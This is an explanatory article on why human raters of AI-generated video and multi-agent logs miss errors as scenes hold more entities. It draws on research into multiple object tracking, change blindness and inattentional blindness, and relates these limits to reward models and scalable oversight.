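# How Human Judgment of AI Outputs Degrades as Scenes Contain More Interacting Entities

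## What a rater has to check when a scene has many entities

A rater is a person who judges AI outputs so that developers can use the judgments to train or compare systems. The output is often a scene, meaning an image, video, simulation or log in which several entities (people, objects or software agents) act over space or time. Raters have more to check as the number of entities grows, and at some point they start to miss errors they would catch in a simpler scene. Psychologists studied the human limits behind this long before people began rating AI outputs.

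A six-second generated video might show eight people cooking in a kitchen. Two of them stand side by side at the counter, one in a blue apron and one in a green apron. A third person carries a pot in front of them, and once that person has passed, the two are wearing each other's aprons. Every frame looks right on its own, so a rater can't find the error by pausing the video. The rater has to be paying attention to those two people, out of eight, just before the third blocks the view, and then remember who wore which apron.

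The kitchen is invented, but generators do make this sort of mistake. *MultiBinder* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies video generation in which users supply a reference picture for each character. As the number of characters rises, existing generators blend their features or give them to the wrong person, so an elderly man may end up with another character's face. *LumosX* (2026) describes similar confusion of characters and positions in two earlier generators. Such errors are therefore more likely in the scenes that give a rater the most to check, although the test set in *MultiBinder* stops at four characters per video, half the number in the kitchen.

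### What raters are asked, and where the answers go

A rater may score one output, choose between two, or list what is wrong with one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, collected both scores and choices. They made 108,000 videos from 16,000 prompts with twelve generators, then hired professional raters to compare 182,000 pairs. For each pair, the raters picked a winner or recorded a tie separately for visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt. They also scored each video from 1 to 5 on the same three dimensions. Three raters judged every sample, and another reviewer settled disagreements.

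Other projects ask raters for different kinds of judgment. In *Human detectors are surprisingly powerful reward models* (2026), raters had to pick the video with the better human appearance, with no neutral option, however small the difference. In *SPOTLIGHT*, by Chinchure, Ravi and colleagues (2025), raters listed the errors in a short video, marking when each began and ended, describing it, and grading how noticeable it was.

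The raters of AI agent logs are usually experts. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts read the records of failed runs and named the one agent and the one step most responsible for each failure. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six experts sorted failures into types, using logs that averaged more than 15,000 lines.

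Preferences enter training through a reward model, a second AI system that learns to predict what raters would choose. In the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model gives each video a number r, and the predicted probability that raters prefer video A to video B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

If two videos have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A video with a one-point lead has a 73% chance, and one with a two-point lead has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices more probable. Liu and colleagues use a variant that also assigns a probability to ties. Developers then adjust the generator so that its videos get higher rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

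Researchers also use ratings to test and rank systems. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) measures automatic video judges against the preferences of fifteen trained raters. In the error lists that Chinchure and colleagues gathered for three generators, Veo 3 had the fewest errors over the same 200 prompts (507), followed by Seedance (517) and LTX-2 (580).

If raters overlook the swapped aprons, the kitchen video counts as clean. It may then beat a duller video with no errors, and the reward model will learn from that choice as from any other. Agreement among raters gives little protection, because raters who all miss the same swap still agree. *Reward Lightning* (2026) reports a respectable Fleiss' kappa of 0.68 among five professional raters on a sample of 1,000 video pairs, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement, but that figure doesn't show whether they missed the same errors.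 Instructions do not necessarily help either. The main points of the guidelines that Liu and colleagues gave their raters include stability between frames, natural movement and a subject that fits the prompt. None of these requires raters to check each person or each pair of people.

Scalable oversight is the study of methods for supervising AI whose outputs people cannot reliably judge unaided. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) concerns systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Raters can also need such methods for a much weaker system when a scene has many entities, because a rater who would spot any one error in isolation may be unable to look for all of them at once.

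### Entity, continuity and interaction errors

An entity error is visible in one entity alone, such as a cook in the kitchen whose hand has six fingers, or an agent in a log whose code fails the tests for its own task. The rater can check for the error by looking only at that hand or that code.

A rater can spot a continuity error only by comparing different moments in a scene. Examples include the apron swap and a pan that vanishes from the stove while off camera. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, found similar errors in the logs of coding agents that hand parts of a job to sub-agents. In one run, the main agent wrote and built a program file, and a sub-agent later replaced it with a differently organised version. In another, two sub-agents happened to use the same temporary folder. One deleted and rebuilt it, and the other continued with the wrong test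 files without detecting the change.

A rater can see an interaction error only by considering two or more entities together. If an onion falls into slices before the knife reaches it, the onion and the knife can each move convincingly while their timing is wrong. One of the logs that Li and colleagues read shows a similar error. A sub-agent wrote a function that returned file permissions as a whole number, while the sub-agent writing the tests expected text such as "755". Either choice was reasonable on its own. The first joint test run produced nine failures, caused by this and other mismatches between the two.

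These definitions are based on what the rater has to look at, regardless of what caused the error. *CooperBench* (2026) includes a case in which one agent's rewrite deleted functions that another agent had just added, while the software that merged their work reported no conflicts. Two agents together caused this error, but it is a continuity error because a rater finds it by comparing the code before and after the merge.

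A rater who checks each entity on its own can miss a large share of the failures. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents separate requests that affected the same software, some of which called for incompatible edits to the same code. In 58% of the failed runs where agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no combination of the two passed the joint tests. A rater who used the individual tests to check those failed runs one agent at a time would have approved both agents' code in most of them. When a single agent received both requests, 92% of its failures were faults in its own implementation. The researchers chose requests that would conflict, so the 58% figure is not an estimate for everyday programming.

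### Why the load grows faster than the number of entities

To find entity errors, a rater has to check each entity, so eight cooks take twice as many checks as four. To find interaction errors, the rater has to check each pair of entities, and a scene with n entities has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Four entities make 6 pairs, eight make 28 and twelve make 66, so tripling the entities from four to twelve multiplies the pairs by eleven.

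The work also grows with the scene's duration. A rater inspecting every pair in the kitchen once a second would make 168 comparisons in six seconds, not counting checks for continuity.

Nobody rates video by checking every pair, and mostly nobody needs to, because not every pair interacts. If the eight cooks work in twos at separate counters, four pairs matter most and the other 24 hardly matter. The same holds for software. Mediratta and colleagues give the example of two agents, one updating a version number and the other setting a limit on stored data. Their changes are in separate parts of the program and combine without trouble. Li and colleagues describe a run in which a main agent launched 20 sub-agents within eleven seconds. Twenty sub-agents make 190 pairs, but each had its own commands to write in its own files, and they shared the code that the main agent had prepared.

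The share of pairs that interact in practice is hard to estimate. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, ran agents on 417 pairs of real changes to Django, a widely used web framework, and found interference in one run out of 834. They also built tasks around twelve Django functions so that one agent would change something the other relied on, and found interference in 97% of those runs. Neither figure is the everyday rate, because the real changes had already passed human review, which may have removed most conflicts, and the built tasks were designed to cause them.

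The rater therefore has fewer pairwise relations to check than there are pairs, but still has to work out which pairs matter. This is not always obvious from the scene. For example, the two people who exchange aprons matter as a pair even though they never touch each other.

### Set size, capacity and the two rates

Set size, n, is the number of entities in the scene that could contain the error, so it depends on the error as well as the scene. In a kitchen with eight cooks, n is eight for a malformed hand but five for a swapped apron if three of the cooks wear none.

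Capacity, written K, is the number of entities a person can track or hold in mind at once under given conditions. The same person may manage more entities when they move slowly and look different from one another. Experiments on multiple object tracking, in which people follow marked objects among identical moving ones, measure K for one demanding case. When n is larger than K, some entities go unwatched at any given moment, so catching a brief error depends partly on luck.

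Two rates describe how well a rater does. The hit rate is the share of flawed cases the rater reports as flawed, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean cases the rater wrongly reports as flawed. Suppose 40 of 100 kitchen clips contain a swap. A rater who reports 30 of those 40, and also reports a swap in 12 of the 60 clean clips, has a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Neither rate means much alone. A rater who flags every clip has a perfect hit rate, and a rater who flags none still judges 60 of the 100 clips correctly. Calculating either rate also requires knowing which clips are flawed, and preferences between videos don't provide that information.

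### Three questions with different answers

One viewing of a clip can give three different measures of a rater's ability, depending on the question. Suppose one of the cooks does have a six-fingered hand, the two people at the counter swap aprons, and the rater notices only the hand. The rater will answer correctly if asked whether anything is wrong with the video, but incorrectly if asked whether the two people kept their own aprons. If asked to list everything wrong, the rater will name only one of the two errors.

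A rater asked whether anything is wrong with a video can answer yes after finding one error, but has to check the whole scene to answer no honestly. Each check is also a chance to make a mistake. Suppose a rater checks every person and every pair of people, with an independent 2% risk of a false alarm on each check. A flawless video with four people and 6 pairs will produce at least one false alarm 18% of the time. With eight people and 28 pairs, this rises to 52%.

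Asking whether a log contains any errors can be uninformative when the log is long. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 debates in which a group of AI agents had reached the right answer. A language model labeled the errors without knowing the outcome and found at least one in 91.2% of the debates. Since such logs nearly always contain an error, a rater needs to know which errors count.

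A rater who is asked whether one particular thing is wrong doesn't have to search the scene for errors. In a kitchen scene with eight people, a rater checking whether the person in blue kept the blue apron can watch that person, and the other seven matter only as visual clutter. How much a narrower question helps depends on what it specifies. In *SoliReward* (2025), raters give a yes-or-no verdict on a single video for each of several dimensions, one of which is deformity of the subjects. They know what kind of error to look for, but in the kitchen scene they would still have to inspect all eight people.

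The hardest question to answer well is "What is everything that is wrong?", because finding one error doesn't end the search. Chinchure and colleagues pooled errors from many raters over two rounds, then compared new individual raters with the pool on 80 videos. One person's list matched 34% of the known errors by description, and 27% when the timing also had to match. The researchers point out that people notice different things and that writing out a long list is tedious, so part of the gap is probably errors that raters saw but left off.

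The experts who worked for Zhang and colleagues had to name one agent and one decisive step per log. The decisive step was the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Often several agents had made mistakes, so the experts had to find and weigh these mistakes before they could name one. Together they spent about 84 hours on the 184 logs, and each expert was unsure of 15 to 30% of the answers.

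## Following several moving entities at once

To catch the apron swap, a rater must be following the right two of the eight cooks. Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this problem since the 1980s, using the multiple object tracking task.

### The tracking task

Pylyshyn and Storm (1988), in *Tracking multiple independent targets*, tested seven students. Each trial began with ten still white crosses on a black screen. Between one and five of them flashed for ten seconds to mark them as targets. Then all ten looked the same again and began to move, changing speed and direction at random every few hundred milliseconds. The students kept their eyes on a small square in the centre, and the computer ended any trial in which they looked away. At least three seconds into the movement, one cross turned into a solid square for about a twelfth of a second. The student had to press a key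 if that cross was a target and do nothing if it wasn't.

At that moment, only its history distinguishes a target from the other crosses, so a student who reliably answers correctly must have followed the targets from the start. The students missed 9.3% of the target flashes overall and 14.4% with five targets, where individual students missed between 6% and 28%. They wrongly responded to a non-target on 4.9% of trials, and this figure did not rise reliably with the number of targets.

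Pylyshyn and Storm built a second display to rule out the possibility that the students were checking one target at a time, fast enough to find each one near where they had left it. It had four targets and four other crosses that moved at about 7.6 degrees of visual angle per second. (A degree is roughly the width of a little fingertip at arm's length.) Every target always had another cross within 1.5 degrees of it. They calculated how well a viewer would do by shifting attention from target to target, remembering where each one was, and taking the nearest cross on return to be the same one. Even with very fast shifts and an allowance for guessing, this viewer would be right no more than about 40% of the time. Eleven graduate students correctly identified 87% of the target flashes.

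Pylyshyn proposed that early vision has a small set of pointers, each of which stays attached to one object as it moves. Other laboratories later found limits close to four objects, and four became the usual estimate of capacity, K, for moving objects.

### A fixed number or a shared supply

On the fixed-number account, a person has about four independent pointers, each of which follows one object. Following three objects is therefore as easy as following one, but a fifth object gets no pointer. On the flexible-resource account, a person divides one supply of attention among the targets. A difficult target needs a larger share, so the number a person can follow depends on the display.

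The 1988 results already fitted the fixed-number account poorly. Errors and response times rose as the number of targets increased from one to five, but under that account they should have stayed level up to about four. Pylyshyn and Storm recognised this and allowed that people might follow several objects in parallel while still drawing on a limited resource.

In *How many objects can you track?*, Alvarez and Franconeri (2007) tested the two accounts by measuring speed limits. Sixteen green circles moved around a screen, their centres always at least 4 degrees apart. Between one and eight of them turned red to mark them as targets, then went back to green. Fourteen observers used the arrow keys to raise the speed until they lost the targets, then lowered it to find the fastest speed at which they could follow every target perfectly for about five seconds. They did this three times for each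 number of targets.

People may misjudge their own limits, so in another session the researchers tested each observer at the speeds he or she had chosen. The observer tracked the targets for six seconds and then decided whether one highlighted circle was a target. The researchers dropped the data from two observers because they made too many errors. The other twelve were right about 94% of the time and were as accurate with eight targets as with one.

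The speed limit fell with every target added, whereas four independent pointers would have kept it constant up to four targets and then let it drop. Going from one target to two lowered it by 30%. Plotted against the logarithm of the number of targets, the limits lay almost exactly on a straight line (r² = .996, where 1 is a perfect fit), so each doubling of the targets lowered the limit by about the same amount. If the 30% figure is accurate, the limit is about 40% of the single-target speed with four targets and about 10% with eight. Alvarez and Franconeri put the ceiling at about eight objects, for very slow movement. They also found speeds at which people could follow one circle but not two.

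People could follow one circle without error at those speeds, so blur alone doesn't explain why they couldn't follow two. They lacked the attention for a second. Under a mixed account, in which four pointers also share a resource, the line would break after the fourth target, but Alvarez and Franconeri found no break. They also describe how, when someone tries to follow four objects at the highest speed manageable for one, the targets scatter as soon as they start to move and the viewer loses all four. A rater who tries to watch everyone in a fast scene may therefore lose track of all of them, rather than just some.

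Tracking accuracy showed the same gradual decline in *Attentional mechanisms in light training tasks* (2025), falling from 85% with two targets to 76% with three and 70% with four. Holcombe (2023) concludes in *The Hemisphere-specific Processing Linking Visual Perception to Cognition* that decades of work have produced no clear evidence for a fixed set of pointers, although he doesn't regard the debate as settled.

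The weakness of the flexible account is that "resource" can come to mean whatever runs out. Measurements of brain activity make the term more specific. Adamian, Akalan and Andersen (2026), in *Object speed and distractor number affect performance but not attentional allocation*, had people follow four of eight red discs for four seconds. The targets flickered at one rate and the other discs at another, so the researchers could separate the brain's responses to the two groups. As the discs moved faster, the share of trials in which people picked out all four targets fell from 97% to 90% and then 82%, but the extra brain response to the targets due to attention did not shrink. In another experiment, adding non-targets also made tracking worse without weakening this extra response. In an earlier study from the same laboratory, adding targets did weaken it.

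Viewers therefore seem to spread their attention more thinly when they follow more targets, while speed and clutter make the same amount of attention less likely to be enough. The researchers analysed brain activity only from successful trials, so attention may have lapsed in the failed ones. Either way, clutter makes a rater more likely to lose track, even when only one person in the scene needs watching.

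### Whether spacing is the real limit

Alvarez and Franconeri also varied how close the objects came to one another. Twelve people tracked four of eight circles for twelve seconds and then clicked on the four they thought were targets. People get some clicks right by luck, so the researchers used a formula to estimate how many targets they had really followed. If a viewer follows K of T targets among m objects and guesses the rest, the expected share of targets clicked is

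P = [K + (T − K)² / (m − K)] / T.

A viewer who follows K of T targets among m objects clicks on those K correctly and guesses with the other T − K clicks. The guesses fall at random on the m − K remaining objects, of which T − K are targets. Someone who follows three of four targets among eight objects will therefore click on 3.2 targets on average and score 80%.

When the circles moved at 7 degrees per second, bringing them closer together reduced the number people followed from 3.6 to 3.3. At 14 degrees per second, the number fell from 3.5 to 2.4. When the circles stayed well apart, doubling the speed made no reliable difference.

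By 2010 Franconeri had come to favour a simpler theory, in which spacing explains all of these limits. As Scimeca and Franconeri (2014) describe it in *Selecting and tracking multiple objects*, attention to one place in the visual field tends to suppress attention to nearby places or merge with it, so a viewer confuses objects that come close. More targets on the same screen have to sit closer together, and faster objects pass close to one another more often in the same time. They report that when researchers equalised the number of close passes, speed no longer seemed to use up any shared resource. If spacing were the only limit, people could follow any number of objects that stayed far enough apart, as fast as they could follow one.

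Holcombe and Chen (2011), in *Exhausting attentional tracking resources with a single fast-moving object*, tested this with objects that were always far apart. Discs circled the centre of the screen on two rings, and people followed either one disc or one on each ring. In the widest version, discs on different rings never came within 7 degrees of each other, well outside the range at which neighbouring objects normally interfere. Adding the second target still lowered the fastest speed people could follow by an average of 0.46 revolutions per second, and the drop was about the same when the rings were closer together.

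In their next experiment, the discs travelled 3.6 revolutions in every trial, so fast discs had no more encounters than slow ones. The speed limit fell from 1.63 revolutions per second for one target to 1.14 for two. This 30% fall matches the earlier figure, but the displays differ so much that the match may be a coincidence. People did even worse than a viewer would have by following one disc and guessing about the other. Holcombe and Chen suggest that people kept dividing their attention between two fast discs and had too little for either.

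Only six people took part in each of these experiments, and two of the six in the first were the authors. However, the drop in performance in the second experiment remained significant without the authors' data, and it is hard to see how crowding could have produced it. The most likely explanation is that crowding causes many tracking errors and that fast movement also makes tracking harder on its own. *Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits* (Jiang, Matuk and colleagues, 2026) points out that the dispute matters little to someone designing a display, because faster objects are harder to follow on either theory. It does affect what to expect of someone rating a video of two dancers at opposite ends of a stage. If only spacing counted, the rater could follow both dancers as well as one, however fast they moved, but Holcombe and Chen's results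 suggest that two fast dancers would be harder to follow than one.

Researchers still disagree about how a person attends to several objects. One possibility is that a single focus of attention cycles rapidly through the targets. Scimeca and Franconeri cite experiments by Holcombe and Chen in which the temporal resolution of tracking was about 7 cycles per second for one target, 4 for two and 2.6 for three, which is roughly what such cycling would produce. If a rater's attention cycled through three people at that rate, each would go unattended for nearly 0.4 seconds, or nine frames of a film at 24 frames per second. Another possibility is that viewers follow the targets as the corners of one changing shape. *Shape-transitions of a morphing illusory contour can be decoded during multiple-object tracking* (2026) gives this idea some support. In that study, changes in the shape of an illusory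 outline could be decoded from people's brain activity while they tracked four of eight items.

### Separate limits on the left and right

Each half of the brain handles what appears on the opposite side of the point a person is looking at, and each seems to have its own limit on tracking. Holcombe and Chen put a second target either on the same side as the first or on the opposite side, again with enough space to prevent crowding. Adding the second target reduced the maximum tracking speed more when it was on the same side. In a further test, the limit was 1.85 revolutions per second with one target on each side and 1.98 with a single target, a difference that could be due to chance.

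Chen, Howe and Holcombe (2013), in *Resource demands of object tracking and differential allocation of the resource*, also found that extra targets on the other side did not significantly change the speed limit, while extra targets on the same side lowered it. At slow speeds, a second target on the same side had little effect. Holcombe's 2023 review cites three studies that estimate the two sides to be at least 90% independent.

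A single value of K therefore combines two limits, one for each side of the visual field, and how much a person can follow depends on where the targets fall. Eight slow objects are easier to follow with four on each side than with all eight on the left. The dividing line moves with the eyes. The people in these experiments stared at a fixed point, while a rater looks around. A rater who stares at a cook on the far left of the kitchen puts the other seven people on one side, where they compete for the same tracking capacity. Looking at the middle of the group would divide them more evenly, but the rater would see each face less sharply.

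### Following positions without knowing which is which

In the standard task, people only have to report which objects were targets. They are much worse at reporting which target was which. In *Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking* (2004), Pylyshyn gave each target an identity, such as a number or a particular starting place. People who had tracked the targets successfully were still poor at recalling which target had which identity. They tended to lose identities when two objects came close together, and more often when both were targets than when one was a target and the other a non-target.

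Such a mix-up is easy to overlook. If targets A and B pass close to each other and a viewer mistakes each for the other, the viewer is still following the same two objects and will get a perfect score on the standard task. Holcombe compares tracking to a "set" in the programming language Python, a collection that a program can check for a particular item but whose items have no order. He also describes an experiment by Hollingworth and Rasmussen in which people quickly lost track of which moving target was which, as if the identities were still tied to the starting positions.

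According to Scimeca and Franconeri, people can keep track of the properties of three or four stationary objects, but only one or two moving ones. One study they cite estimated that people could track two identities, and another estimated 1.4 to 2.6. In their 2026 review, Jiang and colleagues give similar limits of three or four objects followed as a group and one or two followed as individuals. Tracking positions also competes with tracking identities. People who concentrated on positions got better at tracking them and worse at tracking identities, even when the identities stayed visible until the final question.

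Jun Saiki's experiments come closest to what a rater does. In the usual task, viewers have to keep the objects that matter apart from those that don't. For a rater looking for any swap, everyone in the kitchen matters, and Saiki's displays likewise contained only targets. Viewers had to keep track of each object's history, including whether it had changed colour, and the limit was again one or two objects. For a rater who has to check everyone, this figure is probably a better guide than the familiar four.

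Movement can hide even a plain change of colour. Saiki and Holcombe showed people a large field of coloured dots. People easily noticed a dot changing colour when the dots stood still, but missed such changes when all the dots moved. Holcombe's explanation is that a colour change draws attention among still dots but not among moving ones. This resembles change blindness, in which viewers miss large changes when nothing draws their attention to them.

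Holcombe allows that people may know something about the objects they follow. A person can concentrate on one target and keep its features up to date, which may account for some of the identities that people retain. This is probably part of why a narrow question helps a rater, who can give that kind of attention to one cook but not to eight at once.

### A prediction for video raters

These results suggest that as a video scene gains people, raters should start to miss identity swaps among similar, fast or crowded figures before they start to miss the disappearance of a figure who stands apart. This is still a prediction, because the evidence comes from crosses, discs and dots rather than video of people.

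This is because raters need different knowledge to notice the two errors. When someone vanishes from an open part of the scene, a rater can see that a place they were following is suddenly empty without knowing who was there. After a swap, every place still has a person in it and the scene contains the same faces and clothes as before, so a rater can notice the error only by remembering which clothes went with which person.

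A simple calculation gives an idea of the sizes involved. Suppose a rater follows the positions of four people chosen at random, knows the identities of k people, and always notices an error that affects someone covered in the relevant way. With n people in the scene, the rater catches a disappearance with probability 4/n (or 1 if n is four or less). A swap changes two people, and the rater catches it by knowing either of them, so the probability is

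1 − (n − k)(n − k − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

| People in the scene | Disappearance caught, four positions followed | Swap caught, two identities known | Swap caught, one identity known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 83% | 50% |
| 6 | 67% | 60% | 33% |
| 8 | 50% | 46% | 25% |
| 12 | 33% | 32% | 17% |

As scenes grow, raters start missing swaps before they start missing disappearances. A rater who follows four positions notices any disappearance among four people but can already miss a swap. In larger scenes, however, a rater who knows two identities catches swaps almost as often as disappearances, because knowing either of the two people swapped is enough. Capacity alone therefore doesn't make swaps much harder to catch than disappearances, unless the rater can hold only one identity.

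The conditions in which the errors happen should widen the gap. Crowding doesn't affect a figure who stands apart, and if everyone moves slowly, a rater may follow close to eight positions instead of four, enough for everyone in the kitchen. Swaps among crowded figures occur in the conditions where Pylyshyn found that people lose track of which object is which. That loss was greater between two objects the viewer was trying to follow, so a rater who watches both cooks closely may still confuse them.

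The third cook who walks in front makes the rater's task harder. Scimeca and Franconeri describe experiments in which moving objects briefly disappeared, either suddenly or behind something. People were worse at finding them again the farther they reappeared from where they had vanished, which suggests that viewers look for an object where they last saw it. The two cooks at the counter reappear exactly where they vanished, so the rater has no reason to look again. A rater who told them apart by their aprons may conclude that they changed places behind the third cook, as real cooks might.

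The effect could be weaker in real videos, where people usually look less alike than laboratory discs and viewers can use a distinctive colour to follow one figure through a crowd. A swap that puts the only red coat in a scene on a different person should be easier to catch than one between coats in two shades of blue. Movement in a kitchen is also more predictable than the random paths of crosses on a screen, and a rater can replay the clip. On the other hand, the people in most of these experiments knew from the start which objects to follow, whereas a rater has to choose which to follow.

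A rater who has lost track of two similar people may also report a swap when the two have only walked past each other. Among clips without swaps, those in which similar people often cross paths should therefore draw more false reports than equally crowded ones in which similar people stay apart.

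## Changes and errors missed in plain view

Raters can miss an error even when nothing in the scene moves. In the 1990s psychologists found that people searching a photograph can take most of a minute to notice that a large part of it keeps changing. This is an example of change blindness, which is most relevant to continuity errors.

### The flicker experiments

For *To See or Not to See*, Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997) made an altered copy of each of 48 colour pictures of real scenes. In each copy, one object had a different colour, was a few degrees from its original position, or was missing. A computer showed the original for 240 milliseconds, a grey screen for 80, the original again and another grey screen. It then showed the altered copy twice in the same way and repeated the cycle for up to a minute. Ten people looked for the change, pressed a key when they saw it, and then had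 to describe it, so lucky guesses didn't count.

The researchers classed an object as central if at least three of five other people had mentioned it when briefly describing the scene, and as marginal if none had. People took an average of 4.7 seconds to find a change in a central object and 10.9 seconds to find one in a marginal object, although the marginal changes covered about 20% more of the picture. They took 2.6 seconds to notice that a helicopter had moved, but 10.4 seconds to notice that a railing behind some people had moved about as far. A few changes took 50 seconds to find. When the researchers removed the grey screens, the average fell to 0.9 seconds, and people no longer found changes in central objects faster.

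Normally a change produces a flash of motion at one spot, which draws attention there. A grey screen produces flashes all over the picture, so the one caused by the change no longer stands out. The viewer then has to check the scene object by object, starting with whatever seems most interesting.

The researchers gave people more time to memorise each picture by showing each version for 560 milliseconds without a break, but the search was hardly any faster. The flicker didn't make the objects too hard to see either, since people found the changing part much sooner when the researchers named it in advance. Naming the wrong part didn't help. A narrow question, such as one about a single apron, should help a rater in the same way as naming the right part.

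To see a change, a viewer has to compare the new object with the old one. Rensink and colleagues propose that attention keeps an object in a fairly durable short-term store, where it can be compared with its replacement. Without attention, the new image overwrites the old one and the viewer does not notice the change. This protection ends soon after attention moves on, so having attended to the object earlier is not enough. On this account, a rater who studies the blue apron and then turns to the stove just before the third cook walks past is little more likely to notice a change in the apron than a rater who never looked at it.

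Later work suggests that attention isn't always enough either. In *Enhancing change detection of the unexpected in monitoring tasks*, Spak and Nygren quote the psychologist Andrew Hollingworth, who says change blindness can occur because people fail to retrieve a memory or compare it properly. A rater could therefore miss the swap and still remember, if asked, that the person on the left had been wearing blue.

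### How many items memory holds

Before the flicker experiments, researchers had tested people with two brief displays separated by a short gap. Rensink and colleagues point out that viewers did about as well as if they had been monitoring four or five items chosen at random. A simple formula estimates the number of items monitored from a viewer's answers.

Suppose a display contains N items and a viewer holds K of them in memory. After the gap, the experimenter points to one item and asks whether it has changed. With probability K/N it is an item the viewer holds, and the answer will be right. Otherwise the viewer guesses, and says "changed" with probability g. The hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F are then

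H = K/N + (1 − K/N)g

F = (1 − K/N)g

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the guesses and leaves H − F = K/N, so

K = N(H − F).

With eight items, a hit rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, K = 8 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 4. A viewer with the same hit rate but a false-alarm rate of 0.4 would have a K of 1.6, because most of that viewer's hits would be guesses.

The correct formula depends on the question the experimenter asks. If the question is whether anything in the display has changed, a viewer who finds no change among the four remembered items still can't rule out a change in the other four, and has to guess. The false-alarm rate then equals g, and the formula becomes K = N(H − F)/(1 − F), which gives 4.4 for the same two rates. A rater asked whether anything is wrong with a video faces the same problem. Both formulas also assume that only one item changes, whereas an apron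 swap changes two.

Researchers disagree about whether memory holds a fixed number of items, as they do about tracking. On one account, about four items each get a slot and the rest aren't stored. On the other, memory covers everything in view, but each added item makes the memory of all the others less precise. If so, K isn't really a count. A viewer with a rough memory of eight aprons would notice one turning from blue to yellow but miss one turning from blue to turquoise. A value of K measured with obvious changes would then be too high for subtle ones.

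Wutz and Melcher (2014), in *The temporal window of individuation limits visual capacity*, argue that time limits how many objects people can take in at once. They used a mask of random lines to control how long people could read an image before it faded. People could count one object after about 25 milliseconds and two after 50, but needed about 100 for four. On this view, vision can separate roughly four objects before a brief image is gone. This result concerns only counting, though, and even with the full 100 milliseconds, the same people remembered poorly what the four objects were.

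### Missed changes on working displays

People miss changes on ordinary work screens as well as in artificial tests with flickering photographs. Durlach and Chen (2003), in *Visual Change Detection in Digital Military Displays*, had 18 students monitor a digital map that the US Army uses in the field. The map had a fixed icon in the centre and at most one other icon, which could appear, vanish, move, change colour or change into a different type of unit. The students occasionally had to do a small task, such as sending a text message, in windows that covered part of the map.

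When they only had to watch, the students noticed every appearance and disappearance, but missed about a quarter of the changes of unit type. They caught 53% of the changes between the two most similar symbols. They noticed only about half of the changes to the icon's position, colour or type that happened during one of the small jobs or just as the last window closed. That figure is rough, since it comes from eleven changes that eight or nine students each saw. Only one icon could change, so the students can't have run out of memory slots. More likely, the job took their attention away from the icon, and the windows hid the flash of motion that would have drawn it back.

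People miss more changes when a display contains more icons. Spak and Nygren describe an experiment by Durlach, Kring and Bowens on a version of the same display, with 27 icons at the start of each trial. People noticed 79% of single appearances and disappearances, compared with 100% on the nearly empty map. When three icons changed at once, they noticed all three only 37% of the time. They would have noticed all three 49% of the time if they had detected each change independently at the 79% rate, so the changes probably competed for attention.

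Experienced operators have the same trouble. DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues (2004), in *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events*, tested naval personnel on a combat display with eight objects. According to Spak and Nygren, the operators knew about change blindness and knew the experiment was about it. A second screen showed what kind of change had occurred, such as a new course or speed. After the main display went blank, the operators clicked on the object they thought had changed. On nearly a third of the trials, they needed two or more selections to find it. On 15% of the trials, they had made three wrong selections and were doing no better than chance.

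These results allow a rough estimate of K. An operator who remembers K of eight objects will pick the right one first time if it is among those K. If it isn't, the operator can rule out the K remembered objects and guess among the rest. The probability of a correct first choice is

K/8 + [(8 − K)/8] × [1/(8 − K)] = (K + 1)/8.

The operators' first choice was correct in slightly more than two-thirds of the trials, which gives a K between four and five. This agrees with the figure from brief displays. However, the calculation treats all eight objects as equally likely to be remembered, and real operators probably watch the threatening ones more closely.

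Looking at an object makes a viewer more likely to notice that it has changed, but doesn't guarantee it. In an experiment by Vachon and colleagues that Spak and Nygren also describe, people defended a simulated ship while monitoring up to ten aircraft. They missed 13.1% of the changes that made an aircraft more threatening, and 19.8% when they hadn't looked at the aircraft in the five seconds before it changed. Sometimes they looked straight at a changed aircraft and didn't respond, even though their pupils widened.

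### Errors that nobody is looking for

The people in these experiments were expecting changes. But people concentrating on one thing can also miss an unexpected object in full view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, viewers counted passes between basketball players in white shirts, and about half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

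Drew, Võ and Wolfe ran a similar experiment on 24 radiologists in 2013. The radiologists searched five CT scans for lung nodules, which are small abnormal growths. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, each scan had between 100 and 500 images and about ten nodules. In the last scan, a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule faded in and out over five images. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report it. They spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and eye tracking showed that twelve of them had looked directly at it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports that all 25 people without medical training also missed it.

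Hults and colleagues also describe a study in which 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Two-thirds of the radiologists failed to report the mass, and 30% failed to report the lymph nodes. The mass lay outside the chest wall, where someone looking for lung nodules has little reason to search. These misses may be better evidence about radiologists' real work than a missed gorilla, which has no medical meaning.

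Hults and colleagues examined 14 papers on medical settings and concluded that most don't clearly show inattentional blindness. Several experiments included more than one unexpected object, and a person who has noticed one may start looking for others. Some papers, including the one on the gorilla in the scan, don't specify what counted as noticing. These weaknesses leave the cause of the misses uncertain, but participants still missed large, visible things.

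How raters should be instructed depends on why they miss errors. Raters asked to report anything wrong expect errors, but will miss some because their attention is spread over the whole scene. If they are asked only whether a video matches its prompt, they are more like the radiologist looking for nodules, and may not notice that a pan has vanished.

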